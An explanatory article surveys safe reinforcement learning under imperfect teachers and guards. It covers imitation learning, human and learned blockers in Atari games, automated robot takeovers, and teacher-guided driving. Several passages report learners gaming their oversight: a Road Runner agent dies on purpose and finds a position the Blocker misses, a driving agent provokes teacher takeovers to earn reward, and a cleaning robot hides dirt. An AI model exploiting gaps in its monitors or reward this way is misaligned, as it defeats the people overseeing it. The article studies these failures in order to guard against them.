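# Safe reinforcement learning with imperfect demonstrations: guarding a learner against unreliable reward and unsafe exploration

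## How a learner does harm, and what a guard does about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. A program has to make errors to learn from them, and some errors wreck machines or injure people. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to limit that harm. One family of methods uses outside help. A person demonstrates the task or takes the controls when things go wrong, or a second, more cautious program steps in. These helpers also make mistakes, so much of the work is on how to keep the learner safe when its help is unreliable.

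### A car that learns to drive

A program drives a simulated car that has to reach the end of a road. Ten times a second, it receives a description of the car's situation, called the *state*, which includes the car's speed, the edges of the lane and the vehicles nearby. The program responds with an *action*, here a steering angle and a pressure on the throttle or brake. The simulator then moves everything forward by a tenth of a second and returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number, such as +1 for every step in which the car advances along the road. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, usually a neural network. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, this setup is a Markov decision process.

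Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route scores higher. The discount factor also sets how many future steps matter in training, roughly 1/(1 − γ). For this car that means 100 steps, or ten seconds. With γ = 0, only the current tenth of a second would count, so the car would have no reason to brake.

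V(s) is the expected return from state s if a given policy drives from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the car first takes action a, even if the policy would choose differently, and the policy drives afterwards. Suppose a competent policy earns +1 at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, V on the open road is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a stopped lorry appears and one step of hard braking will avoid it, braking loses one reward but lets the drive continue, so its Q is 0.99 × 100 = 99. Accelerating earns one more point and ends the drive in a crash, so its Q is 1. Knowing this difference before the crash would help a guard, but a new learner starts with arbitrary estimates of Q and has to learn the difference.

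The *learner* is the policy in training, which many papers call the "student" or "agent". The *teacher* is the person or fixed policy, competent or not, that demonstrates or takes over during training. A *fallback policy* is one that engineers trust to avoid particular bad outcomes. A *guard* is any mechanism that uses a teacher, demonstrations or a fallback policy to limit harm by the learner.

### Where the harm comes from

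The most familiar source of harm is exploration. A learner must try new actions to discover which ones earn reward, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a catalogue of research problems about accidents in machine learning, points out that common exploration methods ignore danger. They occasionally pick an action at random, or treat every untried action as promising. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) adds that a model-free learner, one that does not build a model of how the world responds, will avoid a disastrous action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and been penalized. Training in a simulator makes these disasters harmless, but Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulators can reproduce people accurately, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

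A misspecified reward does a different kind of harm. It arises when designers can't measure the *true reward*, which reflects what they want, and train the learner on a measurable *proxy reward* instead. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a cleaning robot. Its designers would like to score it by carefully inspecting the office, but they can't do that for every training example, so they check only whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then score well by sweeping the mess under the rug. The reward for the car above has a similar flaw. A crash loses the car only the rewards that would have followed, so a crash three steps from the end of the road loses it about three points, whether it dents a bollard or kills a pedestrian. More practice doesn't correct these flaws, because it makes the learner better at the wrong task.

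Designers can avoid some of this by rewarding only success, with +1 for arrival and 0 otherwise. This *sparse reward* brings the third source of harm, a long blind search. If success takes ten correct choices in a row from four options each, a learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until it succeeds, every attempt scores zero, teaches it nothing and risks a crash. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) lists catastrophic failures in training and the need for thousands or millions of samples among the reasons robotics had made little use of reinforcement learning. The usual remedy is a denser reward, such as a score for how closely the camera image resembles a description of the goal. But that score is a proxy for success, so it may well bring back misspecified reward.

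It also matters when the harm occurs. *Training cost* counts the crashes, falls or lane departures that happen while the learner is still learning. Harm by the finished policy comes after training, when no teacher is there to intervene. A learner may crash ten thousand times in a simulator and become an excellent driver, while another may finish training without a crash because a human kept taking the wheel, then crash on its first day alone. Some outcomes must never happen, so a low average over training is not enough. Saunders and colleagues use the word *catastrophe* for actions that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. A car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must not hit pedestrians.

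### Copying a teacher, and why the copy drifts

A learner can avoid trial and error by copying a teacher. In *behaviour cloning*, the teacher performs the task, a recorder stores each state with the action the teacher took, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The method needs no reward or exploration, so the learner does no harm during training, but it can do harm when it later performs the task itself.

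Suppose the clone picks a wrong action in 1% of steps on the roads where the teacher drove. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An error can make the next one more likely. If the car drifts half a metre towards the verge, it is somewhere the teacher, who keeps to the middle of the lane, never drove, so the recordings contain no example of what to do there. If the clone never recovers, it spends on average about 37 of the 100 steps off course, compared with 1 if it recovered at once from each error.

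*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general form of this argument. Suppose the clone has error rate ε on the states that the teacher visits, and the task lasts T steps, each with a cost of at most 1. The clone's total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the clone can err at any of T steps, and each error can spoil up to T later steps. In some problems the excess cost does grow that fast.

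Their experiments show the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A person steered, and a simple linear controller learned to steer from the screen image. The controller did not improve with more laps by the person, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The teacher drives first, and a policy learns from the recording. Then the learner drives, and the teacher labels each state the learner reaches with the right action. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher as checking the learner's action and supplying a better one if they disagree. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. On the floating track, with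 one lap of about 1,000 examples per cycle, the kart almost never fell after five cycles and never fell after fifteen.

With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε now measures errors on the states that the learners reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight after it. The usefulness of the teacher's corrections therefore depends on whether mistakes can be undone. On a wide road, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but beside a cliff, u may be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning.

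DAgger on its own gives little protection. The learner's action moves the kart while the teacher only labels the data, so the learner has to get into trouble before the data contain examples of how to get out of it. An optional setting uses the teacher's action some fraction of the time, but at random rather than when the kart is in danger. Falling off the track does no harm in the game, because the kart reappears in the middle of the track, but a real car would need someone ready to brake.

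Theorists have since disputed how serious compounding errors are. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case a learner that can question its teacher does no better than a clone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the clone's total error grows with T rather than T² if the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, one policy serves for all time steps, and training uses the logarithmic loss (which penalises the clone for giving low probability to the teacher's action). Their analysis mostly assumes that the policy class contains the teacher's policy, and they acknowledge that existing theory is too coarse to explain why practitioners so often find interactive teaching worthwhile.

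Imitation is harder when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, and a clone can never match the teacher exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems of this kind in which the error of any smooth, deterministic clone grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system damps out small disturbances by itself. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also distinguishes discrete choices from continuous control. It reports that policies do better when they commit to several actions at a time, as do clones of a teacher whose demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. The old fear of compounding error therefore looks overstated for a program that chooses among words, but not for one that steers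 a vehicle.

### The ways a teacher falls short

Real teachers are often merely mediocre, whereas everything above assumes a teacher worth copying. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that tries to overtake a slow vehicle under a teacher that always stays behind it. If the teacher takes control whenever the two disagree, the car never overtakes, however good the learner's plan is.

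A teacher can also be *unsafe*, which is different from performing poorly, since a fast driver may be less safe than a slow one. Xue and colleagues prove an upper bound on the training cost under their scheme of shared control. One term in that bound is the cost the teacher would incur alone, so some of a reckless teacher's unsafe behavior carries over to a guard built on it.

An *inconsistent* teacher may swerve left around an obstacle one day and right the next. Either choice is fine, but a clone that fits the average of the two drives straight at the obstacle. Foster and colleagues show that inconsistency also increases the data a learner needs. When the teacher acts partly at random and rewards arrive at every step, the quadratic dependence on T returns, unless the problem has other helpful structure.

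Some teachers are good but slow to react. If a person needs one second to react, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres before they can intervene. Saunders and colleagues have a person block bad moves, but they accept that this scheme cannot work for tasks that are inherently fast, and they slowed their games down for the overseer.

The last defect is a lack of *experience of the states that matter*, which is the easiest to miss because the teacher may be excellent. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning algorithm as the teacher. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against the obstacle, because no demonstration began from that position. DAgger fixed this because the planner could work out the right move once the learner was stuck. A human driver who has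 never skidded may not know the right move in a skid, so asking the driver may not help.

### Where a guard can act

Engineers have traditionally used hand-written overrides to prevent dangerous exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot helicopter that climbs whenever it comes too close to the ground. An override works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is hardly true of a program that runs a power grid. The paper also lists more general methods from the literature on safe exploration, which was already sizable in 2016, including demonstrations, exploration within bounds known to be safe, oversight by a trusted policy and oversight by people. Such methods act at four points in the learning process, and many act at two or more of them.

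The most direct is the executed action. The learner proposes, and the guard lets the proposal through or replaces it. A *takeover* is a stretch of steps in which the teacher acts instead, and a *recovery policy* is a fallback policy that steers back from danger over several steps. The *trigger* is the rule that decides when control passes. Write g(s) = 1 when the trigger fires in state s and 0 when it does not; the car then follows a *mixed policy*:

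π_mixed(a|s) = g(s)·π_teacher(a|s) + (1 − g(s))·π_learner(a|s)

When the teacher's intervention works, it stops the harmful action before it happens, which no other kind of guard can do. But the training data then come from a mix of the teacher's and learner's policies, while the trained learner will act alone and reach different states. Xue and colleagues bound this mismatch, and the bound tightens as the teacher intervenes less. Frequent intervention can therefore leave the learner poorly prepared to act without the teacher.

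A guard can instead change the training objective by subtracting a penalty from the learner's reward, which leaves the learner in control. A penalty for crashes has no effect until the learner crashes. A penalty for departing from a *base policy*, often one imitated from people, restrains the learner from the start, but only towards whatever the base policy does. This departure is usually measured with the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another.

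A gentler way to help is to shorten the learner's blind search. Engineers can put demonstrations into its memory before it has tried anything, or start its attempts close to the goal. Saunders and colleagues expect an imitated starting policy to be much safer than a random one. They warn that it does not guarantee safety, because any departure from the human's behaviour may be unsafe and further reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour that the imitated policy did not have.

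Finally, the learner itself can guard against harm by deciding when to ask the teacher for help. This reduces the need for human attention, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expects to run short because a learner may explore too often or too fast for anyone to check. But the learner must be able to tell risky actions from harmless ones, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. It most needs help in states that it wrongly takes to be safe, where it is unlikely to ask.

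Constrained reinforcement learning, a related approach, gives the learner a safety function separate from the reward and searches for the highest-return policy that keeps expected harm, or the probability of harm, below a set limit. It requires designers to quantify harm in advance, whereas a guard can rely on the judgement of a person or a fallback policy, even when nobody has expressed that judgement as a formula.

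How well a guard protects depends on what triggers it, what action it substitutes, what the learner learns from the episode, and which signal the guard relies on. In the helicopter example, low altitude triggers the override, which replaces the learner's action with a climb. The guard relies on the altimeter, so a faulty altimeter disables it without anyone noticing. What the learner learns depends on which action the training data record. If they record the climb, the learner may come to climb by itself. If they record the learner's own dive, followed by safe flight and a good reward, it learns that diving at the ground is harmless, and this error persists after the engineers remove the override.

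## A person blocking catastrophic moves in Atari games

A guard can also penalise the learner for proposing a blocked action, so that the learner doesn't treat the action as harmless. Saunders and colleagues tried this on Atari games in 2017, and their experiment shows what human blocking can achieve, how it fails and how much human labour it requires.

In Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), a person sees the state s and the learner's proposed action a at every time step. If the action is harmless, it goes through. If it would cause a catastrophe, the person sends a safe action a\* to the game instead, and the learner receives a penalty r\* in place of the reward that a\* earned. The penalty signals that the proposal was bad without the catastrophe having to happen.

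Nobody can do this for a whole training run, which lasts millions of frames. The system therefore records each state and proposed action, along with whether the person blocked the action, and uses supervised learning to train a classifier, the *Blocker*, to predict these decisions. Once the Blocker does well on held-out examples, it permanently takes over from the person.

### Three games with invented catastrophes

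Dying in an Atari game causes no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases a bird along a road, the bird must not lose a life on Level 1.

The overseer can prevent any of these outcomes with a correction at the last moment. In Pong, for instance, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. Losing a point would have been a much harder catastrophe to guard against, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Because the chosen catastrophes are visible just before they happen, the overseer has to recognise imminent danger but needs no skill at the game. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), an interview about the experiment,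 Saunders argues that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best one.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down. The Blocker then replaced them for 12 to 24 hours, with the games at full speed. It was a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, that computed a danger score from the screen and the proposed action. It blocked any action whose score exceeded a threshold. Since a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, the researchers chose the threshold to avoid misses, even though this meant blocking some harmless moves. Researchers can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the learner has enough freedom to learn the game.

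In Pong, the Blocker replaced every blocked action with moving the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the learner's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, it rejected the action and made the learner choose again, with a penalty for each rejected choice. The action with the lowest danger score was always allowed, so the learner always had a move. But if every available action is deadly, this rule lets one through.

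A guard's interventions can also limit the data it is trained on, as happened in Space Invaders. The learner starts on the left of the screen, and after the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many games it never went near the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would have needed 70 hours to collect examples at all three. They solved the problem by starting some games with the learner in the centre or on the right.

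Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained with, including one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At the lower rate, a run of 10 million frames still contains about 1,000 deaths.

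### Why a penalty alone does not last

A simpler scheme would penalise catastrophes without blocking them, with the expectation that the learner would stop after causing a few. Saunders and colleagues also tested this, training a second learner that received the penalties but was no longer blocked after the initial period of human blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward the learner could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never be worth causing. The learner caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

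There were two possible explanations in Pong. The learning algorithm, A3C, picks actions at random according to probabilities it assigns them, so it will occasionally pick even a very unlikely one. Alternatively, the learner might have been forgetting that the forbidden zone was bad. To test these explanations, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong learner trained under HIRL proposed a catastrophic action, with the Blocker still in place. They removed the randomness by making the learner always pick its most probable action, and stopped further learning by setting the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of experience, to zero.

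| How the learner picks an action | Attempted catastrophes per game, still learning | Attempted catastrophes per game, learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Draws at random from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always picks the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate of attempted catastrophes rose when the randomness was removed but the network kept learning. Freezing the network lowered the rate in both rows. Some of the frozen learner's attempts came from random draws, because they disappeared when it always picked the most probable action, but most of the problem came from continued learning. Saunders and colleagues also found that after the network had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

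Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had described the mechanism in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. Once a learner avoids catastrophes, they almost disappear from the experience its neural network trains on, while the network keeps changing to fit everything else. Its estimates for the dangerous states drift, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*, and eventually the learner enters one of those states again. A bigger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the network now has few examples of the penalty to learn from.

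Their own remedy keeps the memory of danger outside the learner. A separate classifier, the *fear model* F, estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a few moves. It trains on a dedicated store of dangerous states, in equal numbers with safe ones, so the dangerous states never fade from its data. The learner's target for Q then becomes:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ·F(s′)

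Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and λ sets the strength of the fear term. In the game Asteroids, this learner scored higher and lost fewer lives than an ordinary one. However, the store of dangerous states grows only when catastrophes occur, so the method suits simulators and cannot achieve HIRL's goal of zero catastrophes.

Forgetting is the strongest reason to keep the Blocker in place after the learner seems to have learned to avoid catastrophic actions. In the interview, Saunders says the hope is that HIRL produces a policy that no longer proposes blocked actions and should then be safe to deploy. The Pong figures support that hope only for a policy that has stopped learning. Even then, a policy frozen when its probability of a catastrophic action was 0.3 would presumably stay at that level, so engineers would have to test the frozen version before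 removing the Blocker.

### When dying earns points

Road Runner was harder for the Blocker because the score is only a proxy reward for playing well, and the catastrophe, dying, can increase it. If the bird dies at a precise moment on Level 1, it repeats part of that level, where a learner can earn more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. Learners discover this and die on purpose. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), a study of learning from recorded human play, also reports that learners typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit very different from how people play.

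An early version of the Blocker seemed to have solved this, as deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames the death rate climbed almost to that of an unguarded learner. Videos showed that the Blocker still prevented the usual way of dying, but the learner had found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, and Saunders and colleagues presume this is why the Blocker missed it.

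A misspecified reward makes such gaps much more dangerous. Suppose a Blocker catches 999 out of 1,000 equally likely ways to die. If the learner only dies by accident, the Blocker cuts deaths about a thousandfold. If dying earns points, the learner is penalised for the 999 blocked deaths and rewarded for the remaining one, so training pushes it towards that one until it dies that way in every game. The Blocker's accuracy on past data is then a poor guide to its future performance, because the learner is in effect searching for its mistakes. In Pong, the Blocker did stop a learner that sought out catastrophes, but being close to the bottom of the screen is far easier to recognise than every way of being caught by a coyote.

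After the failure, Saunders and colleagues went through the 20,000 frames that had trained the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. So labelling errors probably caused much of the trouble, along with the odd position on the screen. The overseers had designed the experiment and knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe, yet they made enough mistakes to weaken the Blocker badly, so a tired driver or a hired labeller is unlikely to do better.

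### What the overseer's time costs

The total time C that a person must spend watching is the time needed to gather enough examples for the Blocker:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

t_human is the time the person needs for one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic proposals the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic proposal. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

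The third factor, ρ, grows during training. A fresh Pong learner tried to enter the forbidden zone constantly, but after about 200,000 frames it had mostly learned not to, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the learner had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues take as the minimum for a person, it would have taken two weeks. Guarding a safer learner this way therefore takes more of the person's time, because they wait longer for each mistake.

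Catastrophes that arise late in a task require even more human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of many rooms, a learner of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing all of that training would take a year or more. They conclude that HIRL in this form would not scale to most other Atari games, let alone to richer environments.

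They also suggest ways to reduce the time the person spends watching. A learner could seek out catastrophes early, while the person is still there to block them, which lowers ρ. A learner that needs less experience would reach every kind of danger sooner. The person could also take breaks while the learner is in familiar territory and return when it reaches somewhere new. That last idea depends on an alarm that never misses a new danger, so the hard part becomes building the alarm instead of the Blocker.

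### Automating the takeover in 2026

Robotics researchers face the same problem. In human-in-the-loop training, a person watches a real robot learn and takes over whenever it goes wrong. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that having to watch constantly limits how long such training can last, because people tire, react late and cost money. Their system, AutoSERL, uses a single successful demonstration to guide the robot and recover from failures. Two related systems from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore go further in automating the decision to take over.

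Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, start from the observation that people often take over because a robot is making no progress, even though nothing dangerous is happening. *Q-OIL* (2026) offers some support for this. Eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and the robots had been making less progress than usual just before the takeovers. This is hardly surprising, because the participants' job included stepping in when progress was insufficient. The corrections were also unreliable. According to reference estimates of each action's value, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, which is a reason not to treat every takeover as an expert demonstration.

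UniIntervene therefore uses lack of progress as its trigger. Before training starts, a network learns from recordings to estimate how far a task has advanced. In a successful recording, its target rises evenly from 0 to 1, and in a failed one it stays at 0. During training, the system tracks this estimate V and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected 0.005 per step:

R_t = (1 − V_t) × Σ 0.9^i × (0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}), for i = 0 to 7

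ΔV is the change in V over one step, and older steps count for less. R is about 0.023 if V has stayed at 0.2 for eight steps, and about −0.068 if V has reached 0.2 by rising 0.02 per step. A second network predicts R, and the system takes over when the prediction reaches zero. A brief pause, such as when the gripper lines up a part, doesn't trigger a takeover if the preceding steps went well.

The system then searches a memory of earlier attempts for the most similar stalled state that later led to good progress. A recovery policy trained by behaviour cloning moves the arm towards that later state. The system adds the resulting data to the learner's training memory. Unlike HIRL, the method adds no penalty for the action that the guard replaced. The learner still receives a reward for completing the task, so takeovers are not its only training signal.

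Deng and colleagues compared UniIntervene with HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person makes all the corrections, on a real robot arm. The five tasks were picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a computer memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. After training, average success was 88% with UniIntervene and 81% with HIL-SERL, and a person controlled 14.6% of training steps rather than 34.3%. Each method had 20 trials per task, or 100 in total, so the seven-point gain in success could be chance, but the fall in human control is much larger.

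UniIntervene's estimate of progress stays fixed while the learner improves, so its rule for when to help can become outdated. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training. The scheduler chooses among three controllers: the learner itself, a routine that steers the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and a program called CodePolicy that assembles movements and gripper actions from the estimated positions of objects. It estimates the return from each controller, subtracts a penalty for using help, and picks the available controller with the highest result. At intervals the learner must work without help, for longer periods as it succeeds. Without these periods, the scheduler might keep choosing the reliable program and never collect evidence that the learner had improved.

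On five similar tasks, average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for both HIL-SERL and the original UniIntervene. People controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 14.29% for AutoSERL, 18.84% for UniIntervene and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. Automated helpers and people together still controlled 56.04% of training steps on average. In moving a ring from one place to another, the learner's share of control rose from about 36% to 91% as its success rate when acting alone rose from zero to 88%.

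These percentages measure who held the controls, and they depend heavily on how each experiment was run. On the whiteboard task, HIL-SERL needed human control for 30.5% of steps in the first paper and 63.11% in the second. The percentages also leave out the effort of preparing the automated helpers. When Lin and colleagues removed CodePolicy and allowed no human corrections, the learner succeeded so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from, and its success rate fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Some of the reduction in human corrections therefore depends on having a program that can already do much of the task.

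Most importantly, the percentages leave out the time spent watching, which the HIRL formula counts. Both systems keep a person available to take over when the robot does something unsafe, since neither trigger is designed to detect danger. In the ring task, the person controlled 0.30% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds, but somebody had to be ready to intervene for all 131 minutes of training.

Two hours of watching is practical mainly because these robots learn from far less experience than the Atari learners did. The longest run took 82,000 steps, whereas the Road Runner learner found its exploit after 16 million frames. This answers the objection that oversight takes too much human labour, at least for a single robot arm at a table, but it doesn't help to build a Blocker for rare dangers. If a learner proposes a catastrophic action only once in 100,000 observations, as the experienced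 Pong learner did, a run of 82,000 steps may contain no examples from which a classifier could learn when to intervene.

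## Simulated driving under a teacher that may be worse than the learner

A guard that contains a competent driver doesn't need examples of catastrophe, because it can compare each of the learner's choices with what that driver would do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) built such a guard for a simulated car in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. It worked well with a good teacher, but a mediocre one held the learner back. Three of these researchers then worked with Xue on Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), in which the teacher takes over only when the learner's choice is likely to lower the return. This lets the learner surpass its teacher but makes the guard depend on the reward.

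### Taking over when the learner acts unlike its teacher

In Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the teacher is itself a trained policy, so it gives every possible action a probability. When the learner proposes an action, the guard checks how probable that action is under the teacher's policy. If the probability is at least a threshold η, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the teacher draws an action from its own policy, and the car executes that instead. On a straight road, a good teacher makes small corrections and almost never turns the wheel hard, so the guard would replace a hard turn. (Steering and throttle vary continuously, so these are strictly probability densities, but the rule is the same.)

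This guard works without a hand-written definition of danger. Peng and colleagues compared it with a hand-written rule that triggered whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. Learners trained under that rule reached their destination in 57% of tests, compared with 85% under EGPO. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing rules that cover every dangerous situation.

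The protection depends on how safe the teacher is. Suppose its chance of an unsafe action is at most p in every state. Peng and colleagues derive an upper bound on the expected number of unsafe steps during training, with later steps discounted:

p/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

K is the size of the largest set of actions the guard allows in any state. Raising η shrinks both 1/η and K, so a stricter guard gives a tighter bound. With p = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 12, compared with 0.1 for the teacher driving alone. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, which is false when its policy is concentrated on a narrow range of steering angles. The experiments are therefore better evidence of EGPO's safety than the theorem.

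A learner can exploit this kind of guard by constantly provoking takeovers. The car stays safe and keeps earning reward while the teacher has control, so the learner scores well without learning to drive. EGPO therefore sets a limit of 20 takeover steps per episode and adds a takeover penalty that grows while the learner exceeds the limit. When Peng and colleagues removed this penalty, the learner drove straight at the edge of the road. It then failed every test, because the teacher was no longer there to take over.

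The learner also trains on the teacher's actions during takeovers, using an extra training term that raises the estimated Q of those actions and lowers that of the actions the learner would have chosen. Without this term, success fell from 85% to 80%, a small change given how much the results varied between runs.

Peng and colleagues ran their experiments in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads and traffic automatically. The car earns reward for progress along its route and 20 points for arriving, while a collision adds 1 to the cost. Each learner trained on 100 scenes for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and then drove alone in 50 new scenes. The team repeated every experiment five times.

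| Method | Success in new scenes | Cost per episode in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher driving alone | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning (SAC) | 65% | 2.21 |
| Constrained reinforcement learning (PPO) | 43% | 1.03 |
| DAgger | 66% | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 57% | 0.13 |

EGPO almost matched its teacher's success rate with less than half the teacher's safety cost, and its safety cost during training stayed close to zero. Behaviour cloning had the lowest safety cost in the tests, but the cloned driver averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO, and often failed to reach its destination.

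These figures leave out the teacher's own training. It learned to drive through a long run of reinforcement learning, and any crashes it caused then do not count towards EGPO's total. Outside a simulator, a person could be the teacher. In a small trial with one person supervising on one map, the learner reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, at a total training cost of about 6. A constrained learner without a teacher needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, at a cost of about 450.

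### How a mediocre teacher holds the learner back

Peng and colleagues also tried two less-trained versions of the teacher, which succeeded in 60% and 30% of tests. With these teachers, training cost rose and the learners received less reward. The researchers suspected that a less-trained teacher takes over erratically and disrupts the learner's exploration.

Xue and colleagues illustrate a more basic problem using a teacher that always stays behind a slow vehicle. The teacher gives pulling out almost no probability, so EGPO's guard always blocks the move, and the training data contain no evidence that overtaking is better. EGPO also penalises the learner for triggering the teacher's takeover, and its extra training term lowers the estimated Q of pulling out. The learner therefore loses a plan that was better than the teacher's.

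The learner also has less freedom when the teacher's behaviour varies less. EGPO did very badly with a teacher trained by the SAC algorithm. According to Xue and colleagues, this teacher was less random than their usual one, so fewer of the learner's actions had a high enough probability to pass. A skilled but rigid driver may therefore be a poor choice of teacher for this guard.

Language-model agents can run into a similar limit even when the teacher never takes control. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) trained agents on household, shopping and science tasks, with a second model as the teacher. Permanent supervision helped early on but then held the learner near the teacher's level. When the researchers instead removed the teacher for good after the learner became competent, the learner went on to outperform it in all three environments. But if the teacher also prevents accidents, removing it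 would remove that protection.

### Judging an action by the return it leads to

TS2C keeps its teacher throughout training but changes the reason for taking over. As in EGPO, learner and teacher share control through a mixed policy, and g(s) = 1 means that the teacher acts. The new trigger is:

g(s) = 1 if V_teacher(s) − E[Q_teacher(s, a)] > ε, and 0 otherwise

V_teacher and Q_teacher are V and Q for the teacher's policy, so both assume that the teacher drives after this step. E averages Q over the actions the learner might choose. The difference is the expected return lost by letting the learner act for one step. In the earlier example of the stopped lorry, a competent teacher brakes, with an expected return of 99, while accelerating has a Q of 1. If the learner is certain to accelerate, the difference is 98, and the teacher takes over at any sensible threshold.

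Suppose that following the slow vehicle earns 0.5 per step, so that V_teacher is 50. If the learner pulls out and the teacher would then speed up along the free lane, Q_teacher is higher than 50 and the learner keeps control. Even if the teacher would drop back behind the vehicle, the detour might reduce the return by only half a point. This is below the threshold of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used, so the learner could continue with the next part of the manoeuvre.

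The teacher's ability still matters because Q_teacher scores actions as if the teacher will finish whatever the learner starts. A half-completed overtake therefore scores poorly if the teacher would handle it badly, even when the learner could complete it safely, and the trigger may then block a good plan.

Averaging over the learner's possible actions creates a different risk. Suppose that in front of the lorry the learner brakes with probability 0.99 and accelerates with probability 0.01. The average Q is 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 1, or about 98, and the expected loss is 0.98. This is below a threshold of 1.2, so the trigger does not fire, and one time in a hundred the car drives into the lorry. EGPO's rule would catch the acceleration because it checks the action the learner has drawn. A guard that must prevent individual catastrophes should therefore evaluate the chosen action.

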